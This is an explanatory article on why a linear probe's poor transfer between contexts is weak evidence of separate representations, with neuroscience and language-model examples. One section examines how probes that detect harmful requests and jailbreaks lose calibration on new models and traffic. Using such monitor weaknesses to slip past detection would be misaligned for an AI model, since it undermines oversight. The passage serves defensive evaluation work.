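# When poor transfer of a learned map does not show that representations are separate

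## Learned maps and the inference from failed transfer

An artificial neural network processes an input by computing lists of numbers, and a brain region responds to a stimulus with a pattern of activity across its neurons. To study what such a system represents, researchers often fit a simple map from this activity, whether artificial or neural, to a variable such as whether a statement is true, which way an arm is moving, or what object a person is looking at. If the map predicts the variable on examples not used to fit it, the activity carries information about that variable. Many researchers then apply the same map in a new setting, find that it fails, and conclude that the system represents the variable separately in the two settings. This conclusion affects practical questions, such as whether one lie detector could work for every subject a language model might lie about. But the failure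 alone cannot support it, because a map can fail for many reasons unrelated to separate representations.

### Activity, probes and scores

The list of numbers for one input is an activity vector, x. Each entry belongs to one unit: a hidden unit in a network, a neuron in an electrode recording, a voxel (a small cube of tissue) in a brain scan. A linear probe multiplies each entry by a weight, sums the results and adds a constant:

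score = w·x + b

For a yes-or-no variable, researchers usually use logistic regression, which finds the weights w and constant b that minimise the average of log(1 + exp(−y(w·x + b))) over the training examples. Here x is the activity vector, and y is +1 for one class and −1 for the other. Most researchers add a penalty on large weights because an activity vector can easily have more entries than there are training examples. The probe predicts "yes" when the score w·x + b is above zero. For a continuous variable, such as an object's position in an image, researchers fit a linear regression instead and use the score as the prediction.

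A context is a dataset, task, domain or condition in which researchers record activity. They train the probe in context A, then test it in context B without changing its weights or constant. Its performance in B is its transfer. Common measures of performance are accuracy, AUROC and R squared. Accuracy is the share of correct answers, and it depends on the threshold. AUROC, which needs no threshold, is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance level. R squared is one minus the ratio of the mean squared prediction error to the variance of the target, so it is negative when the probe does worse than always guessing the average.

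Accuracy, AUROC and R squared can disagree badly. For example, a network with two units might produce activity near (1, 0) for true statements and near (−1, 0) for false ones in context A, with a little scatter, so the fitted probe copies the first unit. In context B, the activity is near (4, 0) for true statements and near (2, 0) for false ones. The difference between true and false is the same as in A, but every score is positive, so the probe classifies every statement as true and accuracy is 50%. AUROC is 1 because every true statement still scores higher than every false one. R squared, with targets of +1 and −1, is −8 because every prediction is off by 3, which gives a squared error of 9 against a variance of 1.

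Now suppose that in B true statements land near (0, 1) and false ones near (0, −1). All the scores are close to zero. Accuracy is again about 50%, AUROC is 0.5 and R squared is about 0. A researcher who reports only accuracy therefore cannot distinguish a code that the contexts share entirely from one that they do not share at all, and R squared is much lower for the shared code.

In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) trained probes to read the positions of people and animals in cartoon scenes from a vision model's features, then applied them to scenes in another drawing style. R squared fell as low as −58.8, even after they subtracted each style's average. They attributed this to a difference in the scale of the features between the two styles. When they rescaled the probe's output using half of the data from the new style, R squared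 was 0.16 in one direction of transfer and 0.31 in the other. These values are modest, but they indicate a partly shared code despite the very low R squared before rescaling.

### The inference, step by step

Written out, the argument from failed transfer runs as follows.

1. A probe trained in A predicts the variable on new examples from A.
2. A second probe, trained in B, predicts the variable on new examples from B.
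3. The probe from A, applied unchanged to B, does little better than chance.
4. If A and B shared a representation, the probe from A would work in B.
5. So A and B use separate representations.

Steps 1 to 3 are measurements, but they establish somewhat less than they seem to. Kutluozen and colleagues show that a linear probe can recover almost any smoothly varying quantity even from a random network, if the network is wide enough. A probe's success within a context therefore means that the variable is available, but is little evidence of how the system organises it. The argument depends mainly on step 4, a claim about geometry that no one has measured. This claim is false whenever something other than the representation can stop a probe from working.

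Neuroscientists have long made this argument. Kaplan, Man and Greening (2015), in *Multivariate cross-classification*, review dozens of studies that train a classifier on brain activity in one condition and test it in another. In one of these studies, Dinstein and colleagues (2008) scanned people while they made or watched the hand shapes of rock, paper, scissors. In the anterior intraparietal sulcus, a classifier could tell the shapes apart within either condition, but a classifier trained on one condition failed on the other. Kaplan and colleagues took this to raise the possibility that the region holds different patterns for doing and seeing, perhaps in two intermingled populations of neurons. Oosterhof and colleagues later found above-chance transfer between performed and observed actions in the same region. They had chosen their voxels along the surface of the cortex, and Kaplan and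 colleagues suggest that this better selection may explain the different result. If so, the earlier failure resulted from the choice of voxels and was not good evidence that the neural patterns for doing and seeing are separate.

Some papers draw a more limited conclusion from failed transfer. In a cycling task, the same hand velocities occur in forward and backward pedalling, but at different phases of the cycle. *An emerging view of neural geometry in motor cortex supports high-performance decoding* argues that if correlations with velocity dominated the activity, decoders that rely on them should transfer from one pedalling direction to the other. None of the tested methods did. This result counts against the view that velocity correlations dominate the activity, which is a weaker claim than that the brain keeps two separate codes for velocity.

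Researchers have since applied the argument to language models. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained probes on seven question sets to predict from a model's activity whether its answer was correct. Probes transferred among three sets of factual questions, but poorly between those sets and the biology and mathematics sets. Most pairs of probes had weight vectors with a cosine similarity below 0.5. The researchers concluded that different domains occupy "orthogonal subspaces" of the model's activity. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) call the inference from failed transfer "flawed", because a shared direction may exist even if training did not find it.

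### Four meanings of "separate"

Part of the trouble is that step 5 can mean at least four things.

"Separate" may mean that the code directions differ, so that when the variable changes, activity moves in one direction in A and another in B. Sandhaeger and Siegel (2023) frame the question this way in *Testing the generalization of neural representations*. They define the representation of a variable as the difference in activity between its values, and count two representations as identical when the difference vectors lie along one line, whatever their lengths. A transfer score bears more directly on this meaning than on the other three, but only under certain conditions. Even then, transfer weaker than identical representations would produce shows only that the representations are not identical. The angle between the difference vectors could be anywhere from slightly above zero to 90 degrees.

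The researcher also needs to know how much transfer identical representations would produce. Many studies estimate this with the smaller of the two within-context scores. Sandhaeger and Siegel show in simulations that this estimate is too low when the variable is much easier to read in one context than in the other. They derive a better estimate from the geometric mean of the two scores. It works for certain distance measures but not for classifier accuracy, which most researchers report.

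Soto and Narasiwodeyar (2023), in *Improving the validity of neuroimaging decoding tests*, set a stricter standard for sameness. They count a representation as invariant only if the activity does not change at all when the context does. At the other extreme is a representation that changes completely, and they think most real cases lie in between. The first version of context B above, with averages at (4, 0) and (2, 0), is not invariant by this standard, although it is identical to A by Sandhaeger and Siegel's. Soto and Narasiwodeyar recommend testing both whether the probe from A beats chance in B and whether it does worse in B than in A. In their scheme, a context-sensitive or context-specific code is likely if the probe fails to beat chance in B and does worse there than in A. If it fails to beat chance in B but does no worse there than in A, the result is inconclusive. But if accuracy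 is the measure, the probe also fails to beat chance and does worse in the first version of B, where the code direction is the same as in A.

"Separate" may also mean that the representations occupy orthogonal subspaces, and *Independent representations of ipsilateral and contralateral limbs in primary motor cortex* reports something close to this for the two arms. Orthogonality is a claim about all the ways activity varies within each context, not just the one direction that encodes the variable. Orthogonal subspaces predict failed transfer, since a probe whose weights lie within A's subspace gives the same score to everything in B. But transfer can also fail when the subspaces overlap. *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization* describes activity for a player's own position and for the positions of two prey, only one of which the player is chasing. The subspaces partly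 overlapped, yet a classifier trained to tell left from right for the player's own position scored 0.73 on the chased prey and 0.32, well below chance, on the other.

A third possibility is that the two probes have different read-out weights. Almost any two probes do, because the weights depend on the noise in the training data as well as on the code direction. Probes with different weights can still transfer, since many different weight vectors can perform tolerably on the same data. In *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026), probes from two datasets transferred, as measured by AUROC, although their weight vectors had cosines of only about 0.2 to 0.4. Concluding from a failed transfer that A's weights suit B badly therefore adds little to the observation that transfer failed.

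Finally, "separate" may mean that the network uses different mechanisms, so that different parts of its activity drive its output in A and in B. A transfer score gives almost no evidence about this. Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, fitted linear maps from a thing to its category, such as from Osaka to Japan, in five domains including places, people and organisms. A map from one domain often identified categories in another fairly well. But when they added and subtracted the same learned vectors to change the model's output, they succeeded much less often outside the domain where the vectors were learned, and almost never for some pairs of domains. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports a related result for one model before and after post-training (the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant).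 Probes for the authorship of a text transferred between the two versions with little loss at the positions of the text itself, but less well at the position where the model forms its answer. The information stayed in the same place, but the model used it differently to produce an answer. In both studies transfer was good even though the mechanism differed, so there is no reason to expect poor transfer to be a better guide to the mechanism.

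### What goes into a transferred score

A simple model of activity makes it possible to say which facts a transfer score depends on. In context c, let

x = m_c + y g_c u_c + noise

Here y is the variable, +1 or −1 in the two-class case. The vector m_c is the midpoint between the average activity of the two classes, which is also the overall average if the classes are equally common. The code direction u_c has length one. The gain g_c is the distance activity moves along u_c per unit change in y, which with two classes is half the distance between their averages. The noise has mean zero and covariance matrix Σ_c, which describes how activity varies and covaries when y is held fixed.

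Put activity from B into a probe trained in A, and the score splits into three parts:

score = (w·m_B + b) + y g_B (w·u_B) + w·noise

The first part is the same for every example in B. Training fitted b to m_A, so in B this part is off by w·(m_B − m_A), the dot product of the probe's weights and the context offset. In the two-unit example, this error was 3. Such an error can sharply lower accuracy and R squared, but it leaves AUROC unchanged because adding a constant to every score doesn't change their order.

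Only the second part depends on the variable, and in it the gain is multiplied by w·u_B, which measures how well A's weights line up with B's code direction. If the gain is lower in B, the classes move closer together on the probe's scale. If it is higher, they move apart, which does not reduce AUROC but makes a regression probe overshoot. w·u_B can be near zero for different reasons. The code directions in A and B may be at right angles. Noise and a shortage of data in A may have tilted the weights away from A's own code direction. Or the probe may have learned a shortcut cue, a feature that goes with the variable in A but not in B. For example, if the true statements in A happen to be longer, the class difference in A mixes truth with length. Only the first of these reasons is about the directions in which the system encodes the variable.

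The third part averages to zero, so it adds variance to the scores without shifting their mean. Its variance in B is w·Σ_B w, and training in A does not keep this small, because a combination of units that hardly varied in A may vary a lot in B.

The second and third parts together fix how well the scores separate the classes. The signal-to-noise ratio along the probe is

SNR = 2 g_B (w·u_B) / √(w·Σ_B w)

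and if the scores in each class follow a normal distribution with the same spread, AUROC equals Φ(SNR/√2), where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. The context offset has dropped out of the formula. Gain, alignment and noise have not, and the score gives no way to tell them apart: halving the gain has precisely the effect of halving the alignment.

The model does not cover two kinds of failure. First, it treats the code as a straight line, but a system may encode a variable along a curve. Suppose activity traces an arc as temperature rises from 0 to 40 degrees. A probe fitted between 0 and 20 follows the arc's slope over that range and misreads temperatures above 20, even though a single arc covers both ranges. Second, the model assumes that y means the same thing in both contexts. If "true" means factually accurate in A but sincere in B, the labels differ whenever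 a speaker is honestly mistaken. A probe could still read accuracy perfectly and get those cases wrong in B.

### A case in which the inference holds

*How are linear representations learned?* (Yang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) gives conditions under which step 4 is sound, in a short proposition about transfer. The example is a network that represents squares and circles, some red and some blue. Red is the training context and blue is the test context. The red shape direction is the average activity for red squares minus the average for red circles, and the blue shape direction is the same difference for blue items. α is the cosine of the angle between the two directions.

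The probe is the red shape direction, scaled to length one. Take a blue item and subtract the midpoint between the two blue class averages. If D is the distance between those averages (2g_B in the notation above), blue squares now score +Dα/2 on average and blue circles −Dα/2. Let σ be the standard deviation of the scores within each class. With normally distributed scores and a threshold at zero, the share of errors is

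error ≈ Φ(−Dα / 2σ)

When D is four times σ, perfect alignment gives an error of about 2%, an α of 0.5 gives 16%, and directions at right angles give 50%, which is chance. A negative α pushes the error above 50%, to 84% at −0.5, because the probe points the wrong way. *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization* interprets its score of 0.32 this way, as a sign of an inverted axis. All else being equal, transfer gets steadily worse as the two code directions turn away from each other, so a researcher may infer poor alignment from poor transfer.

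The proposition needs all of the following:

- The probe points along the class difference in A. Logistic regression usually points somewhere else, since its weights also respond to the noise.
- The researcher has centred B's activity on the midpoint between B's class averages. Finding that midpoint takes labels from B. Subtracting B's overall average comes to the same thing only when the classes are equally common.
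- The threshold sits at zero after the centring.
- The scores are roughly normal, with the same spread in both classes.
- D and σ stay fixed while α changes.

Most published transfer tests break at least one of the first two conditions, and the last is the hardest to meet. Yang and colleagues note that the error also changes with the class separation or the projected noise. For example, the error is 40% when D equals σ and α is 0.5, and it is also 40% when D is half of σ and alignment is perfect. In the second case, a probe trained in B might still do very well there if other units share the noise, so that the probe can cancel it. Steps 1, 2 and 3 of the inference would then all be true, even though the code direction would be the same in both contexts.

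When the noise changes little, alignment and transfer should move together, and there is some evidence that they do. Yang and colleagues studied 18 bilingual concepts in the language model Gemma 4, such as the difference between an English word and its Spanish translation. When they removed one nonlinear step just before the point where they measured activity, alignment rose for all 18 concepts, and transfer improved or held steady for 17, with an average gain in accuracy of about one percentage point.

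Sometimes the directions do differ. *Dataset-Specific Encoding of Image Content Underlies Cross-Dataset Failure* (2026) studied models trained on brain MRI scans and found that probes for the type of scan often failed on data from a new source. Removing each dataset's average activity did not restore transfer in any of the models, so a simple offset is an unlikely cause. The study then compared the directions themselves. Probes transferred better to datasets whose directions agreed more closely with those of the training data, with a rank correlation of 0.60 over 110 combinations of model and dataset. The failed transfer prompted this comparison, but the conclusion that the directions differ rests on the comparison itself.

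## Shifts in average activity and changes of scale

A probe can fail in a new context even when the variable moves activity in the same direction as before. The simplest causes are a context offset, which adds the same amount to every score, and a change in gain, which stretches or shrinks the differences between scores. Either can make an excellent probe appear to perform worse than guessing.

*The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) uses "mean shift" for the difference in average activity between two classes of answer, which is the signal a hallucination probe has to detect. This differs from a context offset, which is a difference in average activity between two settings, whatever the class.

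### What offset and gain do to R squared

For a regression probe tested in context B, R squared splits into three terms:

R squared = r² − (k − r)² − d²

Here r is the correlation between the predictions and the true values in B. The ratio k is the standard deviation of the predictions divided by that of the true values, and d is the average error, measured in standard deviations of the true values. A perfect probe has r = 1, k = 1 and d = 0.

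Suppose the probe's predictions in B are perfect except that an offset raises each one by two standard deviations of the target. Then d is 2 and R squared is 1 − 4, or −3, although the correlation is still 1. Now suppose there is no offset, but every prediction is three times as far from the average as it should be. Then k is 3 and R squared is again −3, with a correlation of 1. A researcher could make every prediction exact by changing only the intercept in the first case and only the scale factor in the second. The formula also shows that the highest R squared achievable by correcting the intercept and scale is r².

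R squared can also fall because the true values vary less, even if the probe's errors stay the same size. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 4 and are unrelated to the true values. If the true values have a standard deviation of 10, R squared is 1 − 16/100, or 0.84. If their standard deviation is 5 in the new context, R squared is 0.36, and if it is only 2, R squared is −3. The correlation also falls in this example, from 0.93 to 0.78 to 0.45, so using it instead of R squared does not remove the effect of a narrower range of true values.

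Absolute error has similar problems. In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to predict how many tokens (words or pieces of words) a language model had left to write in its answer. They tested each probe on other datasets and checked whether its average error was lower than that of the best constant guess, the median of the test dataset. Probes trained on natural-language questions beat this guess in 29 of 44 cases, while those trained on synthetic counting tasks beat it in only 2 of 28.

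In their results for Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on long reasoning problems was off by an average of 133 tokens on a set of multiple-choice questions and 108 tokens on grade-school mathematics. It passed the test on the multiple-choice questions, where the constant guess was off by 172 tokens. It failed on the mathematics despite its smaller error, because the answers varied less in length and the constant guess was off by only 70 tokens. The constant guess also has an advantage because it is calculated from the test dataset's own lengths, which are not available to the probe. A probe whose predictions were all exactly 200 tokens too high would lose to the constant guess on both datasets, despite a correlation of 1 with the true lengths.

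Differences in the range of answer lengths cannot explain every failure in that study. A probe trained on counting down had an error of 4 tokens when tested on counting down and 184 when tested on counting up, although answers in the two tasks have almost the same lengths. This may be because the number just written indicates how much of the answer is left only when the model counts down. Absolute error alone cannot distinguish such a failure from a simple offset.

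### Accuracy, AUROC and pooled contexts

With two classes, an offset lowers accuracy by moving scores relative to the threshold. Suppose the scores in each class are normally distributed, the class averages are three standard deviations apart, and the threshold is halfway between them. Each average is then 1.5 standard deviations from the threshold, so the probe classifies Φ(1.5), or 93%, of examples correctly. If both classes shift up by three standard deviations along the weights in context B, nearly all the positives are still above the threshold, but so are 93% of the negatives, and accuracy falls to 53%. AUROC is Φ(3/√2), or 0.98, in both contexts.

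A change of scale can have the same effect if it applies to the whole activity vector, including its baseline. Suppose the classes in A average 4.5 and 7.5 on the weighted sum w·x, with a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold is 6. If all activity halves in B, the averages fall to 2.25 and 3.75 and the standard deviation to 0.5. The classes are as distinct as before, but the probe classifies almost everything as negative.

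Within one context, AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so an offset or a uniform change of scale cannot explain why a probe from A has an AUROC near 0.5 on data from B alone. A fall in gain does lower AUROC if the noise stays the same, because the signal-to-noise ratio falls, but it can only bring AUROC down towards 0.5, never below it. In the example above, halving the distance between the classes at the same noise level lowers AUROC from 0.98 to 0.86.

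A shift in average activity does affect the AUROC when researchers compute it over several contexts together. If the two contexts with the three-standard-deviation offset are mixed in equal parts, positives from A score about the same as negatives from B, and the pooled AUROC is 0.87, although it is 0.98 in each context alone. If 90% of the positives come from A and 90% of the negatives from B, the pooled AUROC drops to 0.59, which looks like a near-total failure. With the proportions reversed, it is 0.99, because the offset then adds to the apparent separation between the classes. Readers therefore need to know whether a published AUROC compares examples within a context or across contexts.

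### Thresholds on new models and new traffic

Safety detectors are a practical example, because someone has to choose the score above which they raise an alarm. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes to detect harmful requests in four language models, then applied them unchanged to versions of those models that a developer had trained further on another model's reasoning. On an independent set of requests, AUROC changed by between −0.015 and +0.042. But at the default threshold, the share of alarming but harmless requests that the probes flagged rose from 29–42% to 38–68%. The probes still ranked requests about as well but raised more false alarms, as they would if all the scores had moved up.

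Changing the dataset reduced performance more. Tsatsos chose a threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe requests in XSTest, where safe and unsafe requests contain the same alarming words ("How can I kill a Python process?" is a safe one). The same threshold caught only 19% to 34% of toxic requests from OR-Bench, another benchmark. An offset cannot be the whole explanation, because AUROC also fell, from between 0.88 and 0.93 on XSTest to between 0.67 and 0.84 on OR-Bench. Overfitting may also explain some of the drop. The default threshold of zero caught 59% to 81% of the same toxic requests, so the XSTest threshold must have been well above zero. Tsatsos had trained these probes on all 450 XSTest requests, and a probe with thousands of weights tends to give its training examples more extreme scores than new ones. If he set the threshold on those scores, it would have been too high even for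 new requests similar to those in XSTest.

In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) studied detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. They set each detector's threshold on 200 curated instructions so that 5% of harmless prompts would trigger it. With this threshold, a linear probe had a false-positive rate of 12% to 20%, depending on the model, on one collection of harmless prompts from real users, and 15% to 26% on another. Chance variation from using only 200 calibration prompts could raise the rate to only about 9%. Recalibrating on real-user prompts brought the rate back to roughly 3% to 5%, but it lowered the detection rate, averaged over twelve kinds of attack, from 77–95% to 40–71%.

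A false-positive rate alone does not show how the scores changed. A rise from 5% to 16% could happen if the scores of harmless prompts moved up by about two-thirds of a standard deviation, or if their average stayed the same and their spread became about 1.6 times as wide. Tehabsim and colleagues report that the curated prompts scored lower than those from real users, and the probe's training data included other prompts from the same curated source. This suggests that the rise came at least partly from an offset.

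Even a small change in threshold can matter. Another of their detectors compares a prompt's activity, layer by layer, with that of reference prompts. On attacks that add a specially constructed suffix to a request, it had an AUROC of 0.94 for one model. It caught only 11% of these attacks at a false-positive rate of 5.4%, but all of them at 7.6%.

### Finger movements under new loads

The effects of offset and gain are easier to see when the variable is continuous and researchers report both error and correlation. Mender, Nason-Tomaszewski and colleagues (2023) did this with two rhesus monkeys in *The impact of task context on predicting finger movements*. Each monkey moved its fingers to control a virtual hand on a screen while electrodes recorded 96 channels of motor cortex activity. The researchers changed the context by adding springs that resisted flexion, bending the wrist 23 degrees,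 or both. In one monkey they also recorded forearm muscle activity. They trained linear regressions on normal trials to predict muscle activity and finger movement, then tested them on held-out normal trials and on trials from the other contexts.

The springs changed muscle activity much more than neural activity. In a simpler version of the task, in which all the fingers moved together, finger flexor activity during flexion was 92% higher on average with the springs, while activity on most neural recording channels changed by about 10% or less. A probe trained on normal trials would therefore predict too small an increase in muscle activity, even if the same pattern of neural activity drove the muscle in both contexts.

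The predictions failed in this way. For muscle activity, the mean squared error rose by an average of 189% across muscles and contexts, while the correlation fell by 26%. Predictions for one finger flexor missed its higher starting level and understated its movement-related rise, but followed its time course as well as before. Mender and colleagues remark that such predictions "might only need a bias and scaling adjustment". The gap was smaller for finger position, where error rose by 68% and correlation fell by 19%. For finger velocity, the two changes were similar, at 11% and 13%.

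For muscle activity, the 189% rise in error and the 26% fall in correlation are on different scales, so comparing them directly exaggerates the contrast. Their error measure equals one minus R squared. Suppose, for illustration, that a well-calibrated decoder has a correlation of 0.7 on normal trials, and so an error of 0.51. A 189% rise takes the error to 1.47, which is worse than guessing the average. A 26% fall takes the correlation to 0.52, and the best intercept and scale would then leave an error of 0.73. Refitting those two numbers would therefore remove about three-quarters of the added error, or a little under 60% if the initial correlation were 0.8.

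Offset and gain do not explain the rest. In the clearest case, the monkey stiffened its hand against the springs during flexion by tensing an extensor muscle that is inactive during normal flexion. The decoder therefore predicted no activity while the muscle was working. No intercept or scale factor can correct a prediction that stays flat while the target rises. The fall in correlation ranged from 2% for one flexor with the wrist bent to 69% for this extensor with the wrist bent and springs attached.

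Mender and colleagues also compared the main directions of activity between contexts using principal angles, which measure how far one subspace tilts away from another. The angles between normal and altered contexts were about as large as those between two random sets of normal trials, so activity stayed in much the same subspace when the decoders failed. This makes orthogonal subspaces an unlikely explanation for the failure, but each muscle's code direction within the subspace could still have changed. The comparison also came from the simpler task, in which all fingers moved together.

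When the monkeys controlled the virtual hand directly through a decoder, changes to the load or posture of the real hand made a significant difference in only 1 of 15 tests. The monkeys could see the virtual hand and correct its movement, so a decoder with a modest offset was still usable.

Other recordings also suggest that gain depends on context. *Dynamic range adaptation in primary motor cortical populations* compares neural activity in monkeys during two-dimensional and three-dimensional versions of a task, and attributes the difference mainly to neurons changing the range over which they fire, rather than to a change of aim or speed.

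Ma, Rizzoglio and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised, piecewise linear decoding enables an accurate prediction of muscle activity*, offer a rival explanation for poor transfer between motor tasks. They argue that the relation between neural and muscle activity is curved, so a linear decoder fitted to one task is accurate only for neural activity close to that task's. They sorted neural activity into clusters and fitted a separate linear decoder to each. Two clusters were enough to outperform a single linear decoder for all tasks, and 10 to 12 outperformed a recurrent neural network. But differences in offset and gain between tasks would also produce this result, because each cluster's decoder has its own intercept and weights.

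### Repairs and what each one shows

The smallest correction is to keep the weights from A and refit only the intercept, or threshold, on labelled examples from B. If accuracy then comes close to that of a probe trained in B, the original transfer failed because the threshold was misplaced. The variable can be decoded in B with the weights from A, so the failed transfer is not evidence of separate representations. Researchers should refit and test on separate examples from B to avoid inflating the accuracy.

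Estimating the midpoint between the class averages takes few labels. With 25 examples of each class, the standard error is about 0.14 within-class standard deviations. In the example with classes three standard deviations apart, an error of that size lowers accuracy from 93.3% to 93.1%. Guaranteeing an error rate requires more data. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) studies thresholds that decide when a language model should answer and when it should abstain. For two of the models tested, a threshold from one multiple-choice dataset was so strict that they answered no questions from another. When thresholds were set on the new dataset, the share of questions answered was zero with fewer than 50 calibration examples, 28% with 50 and 70% with 500. The aim was 95% confidence that the error rate was below 10%, and even 25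 correct answers out of 25 leave an upper bound of about 11%.

For a regression probe, refitting both the intercept and the scale tests for offset and gain together. Two parameters are too few to relearn a direction set by thousands of weights, so a large recovery is good evidence that the variable can still be decoded with the old weights. The researcher should also check the sign of the fitted scale factor. A negative factor means that the original probe's predictions fall as the variable rises, which a change of gain cannot cause, so a good fit with a negative factor indicates an inverted code or a misleading cue.

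Centring means subtracting each context's average activity from every activity vector in that context. It removes an offset without labels from B, and it works if the variable has the same average in both contexts. If the averages differ, centring removes part of the signal and can itself cause transfer to fail.

Suppose A and B have identical codes and no offset, with classes three standard deviations apart, but the classes are equally common in A while 90% of the examples in B are positive. The overall average in B then lies 1.2 standard deviations above the midpoint between the classes. After centring, the positives average only 0.3 above the threshold and the negatives 2.7 below it. Centring lowers accuracy in B from 93% to 66%, although there was no offset to remove. AUROC within B is still 0.98. A researcher with labels can avoid the problem by subtracting the midpoint of the two class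 averages, or by computing the average from equal numbers of each class.

The same caution applies to continuous variables. In the finger experiment, Mender and colleagues found a component of neural activity that differed between contexts and correlated strongly with muscle effort (0.91 for flexors and −0.89 for extensors). Subtracting each context's average activity would remove much of this information about effort, because effort also differed between contexts.

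Standardising goes further than centring because it also divides each unit's activity by its standard deviation in that context. This corrects changes of scale that differ from unit to unit, but it can hide a real difference in direction. Suppose two units respond equally to the variable in A, while in B the second responds four times as strongly as the first. The code directions are (1, 1) and (1, 4), which are 31 degrees apart. If each unit's standard deviation is proportional to its response, standardising turns both directions into (1, 1). Good transfer after standardising therefore shows that the contexts share a code up to a rescaling of each unit, which is a weaker result than a shared direction in the original activity.

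Kutluozen and colleagues' test of transfer between two drawing styles shows how these repairs work together. Centring each style's features was safe because both styles used the same distribution of positions for the people and animals. With features averaged over image patches, the correlation between predicted and true positions was 0.91 within a style and 0.65 across styles. Offset and gain don't affect the correlation, and the range of positions was the same, so some of the drop must have another cause, such as a difference in code direction or in noise.

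The R squared of −58.8 mentioned earlier came from a different summary of the features, for which the correlations across styles were 0.38 and 0.53 in the two directions of transfer. Since the offset had already been removed, a value that low implies that the predictions were about eight times as spread out as the true positions. Rescaling the probe's output gave R squared values of 0.16 and 0.31, close to the squared correlations of 0.15 and 0.28, as expected from the formula for R squared.

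They also repeated the test on networks with random weights. For the model they studied most closely, the correlation across styles on patch features was 0.23 with random weights and 0.65 after training. For CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, it was 0.31 with random weights and 0.34 after training. For ResNet-50, an older network, the random version transferred better than the trained one. A probe can therefore transfer between styles because the images themselves are alike, even if training has contributed little or nothing to the shared code.

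## Extrapolation along a curved representation

An offset shifts a linear code and a change of gain stretches it, but both leave it straight. In a curved code, like the temperature arc mentioned earlier, the slope changes along the curve, so a linear probe fitted to one range can fail on the next.

### A parabola and a circle

Suppose one unit has activity x, and the variable is y = x². In context A, x is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best straight line is y = x − 1/6, which has a slope of +1 and an R squared of 0.94. In context B, x is spread evenly between −1 and 0, and the best line has a slope of −1 and fits equally well. A's line has an R squared of −14 when applied to B, and its predictions fall as the true values rise.

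A researcher would find a probe that works well in each context, but the two probes would have opposite weights and fail completely to transfer, even though the rule y = x² is the same in both contexts. Training one linear probe on both contexts together would not help, because its best slope is zero. Matching the range of y would not help either, because y already runs from 0 to 1 in both contexts, while the activity covers different ranges.

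As a second example, suppose two units represent an angle θ as a point on a circle, (cos θ, sin θ). A small change in the angle changes almost only the second unit near 0 degrees and almost only the first near 90 degrees. A probe trained within 20 degrees of 0 therefore has weights along (0, 1), and a probe trained within 20 degrees of 90 has weights along (−1, 0), at right angles to the first probe's. As the angle goes from 70 to 110 degrees, the output of the probe trained near 0 rises by about 3.5 degrees and then falls back. Over this range, the output has zero correlation with the angle, and its AUROC for telling angles above 90 from those below is 0.5.

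The code directions at 0 and 90 degrees are orthogonal, so comparing them would not reveal the curve. About 99% of the variance in each range lies along that range's own direction, so the subspaces would look almost orthogonal too. But a single linear probe trained on all angles from 0 to 90 degrees predicts the angle with an R squared above 0.999.

The two ranges have separate code directions, and a probe trained at one end is useless at the other. The system still has one representation of angle, because the direction turns smoothly from one end to the other, the whole code lies in one plane, and one rule can decode every angle. The local directions determine whether an existing probe will work in a new range, but finding out whether any single probe could cover both ranges requires looking at the whole curve.

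### Covariate shift

Statisticians speak of covariate shift when the distribution of a model's inputs changes but the relation between input and output stays the same. A probe's input is activity. If the true relation is a straight line, enough data from any range of activity will lead to the same line. If the relation is curved, a linear probe is misspecified, which means that no choice of weights reproduces the true relation. Training then finds the w and b that minimise

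average of (f(x) − w·x − b)² over the training activity

where f is the true relation. This best compromise depends on which activity is in the training data. For y = x² with x spread evenly from a to c, the best slope is a + c. That gives +1 for the range from 0 to 1, −1 for the range from −1 to 0, and zero for the two together.

A common remedy is to give more weight to training examples from A whose activity is typical of B. This helps only if A and B overlap, because otherwise A has no such examples. Without overlap, one curved rule and two unrelated rules can also fit all the data equally well, so the researcher needs data from outside A and B to tell them apart.

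### Muscles, pedals and forces

In studies of motor cortex, decoders do much worse on conditions outside the range they were trained on than on conditions between the trained ones. Rizzoglio, Altan and colleagues (2023), in *From monkeys to humans*, recorded from monkeys that pushed with the wrist in eight directions evenly spaced around a circle. They wanted decoders for people with paralysis, whose own muscle activity is not available for training, so they predicted one monkey's muscle activity from another monkey's brain activity. They tried direct decoding, which maps one monkey's brain activity straight onto the other's muscle activity, and transfer decoding, which first aligns the two monkeys' brain activity and then applies a decoder trained on one of them.

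| Training directions | Test directions | R squared, direct decoding | R squared, transfer decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight | All eight | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| Up, down, left and right | Diagonals | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Four neighbouring directions | The opposite four | −0.45 | −0.23 |

Both restricted tests used four training directions, so the number of directions cannot explain why only one test failed. Curvature might explain it, and so might the fact that muscles pull but cannot push. A muscle needed for upward forces may be almost inactive during downward ones, so a decoder trained on downward forces would have little activity from that muscle to learn from. An offset could also have contributed to the negative values. None of these explanations requires separate representations.

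In the cycling task described earlier, decoders failed to transfer between forward and backward pedalling, with most R squared values near zero or negative. According to *An emerging view of neural geometry in motor cortex supports high-performance decoding*, this was likely because neural activity for the two directions occupies nearly orthogonal subspaces. The paper's broader account is that decoders succeed when new activity is close to the training activity and fail when it is far away, regardless of how the movement looks.

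The recordings contain many similar movements with very different neural activity. Among moments when the pedal's position and speed were almost identical, the distance between neural states ranged from 0.02 to 1.46, where 1 is the average distance between any two states. Very different movements, however, always had clearly different activity. A single rule could therefore map activity to movement, as long as it assigned the same movement to several distant states. The parabola similarly assigns 0.25 to both 0.5 and −0.5.

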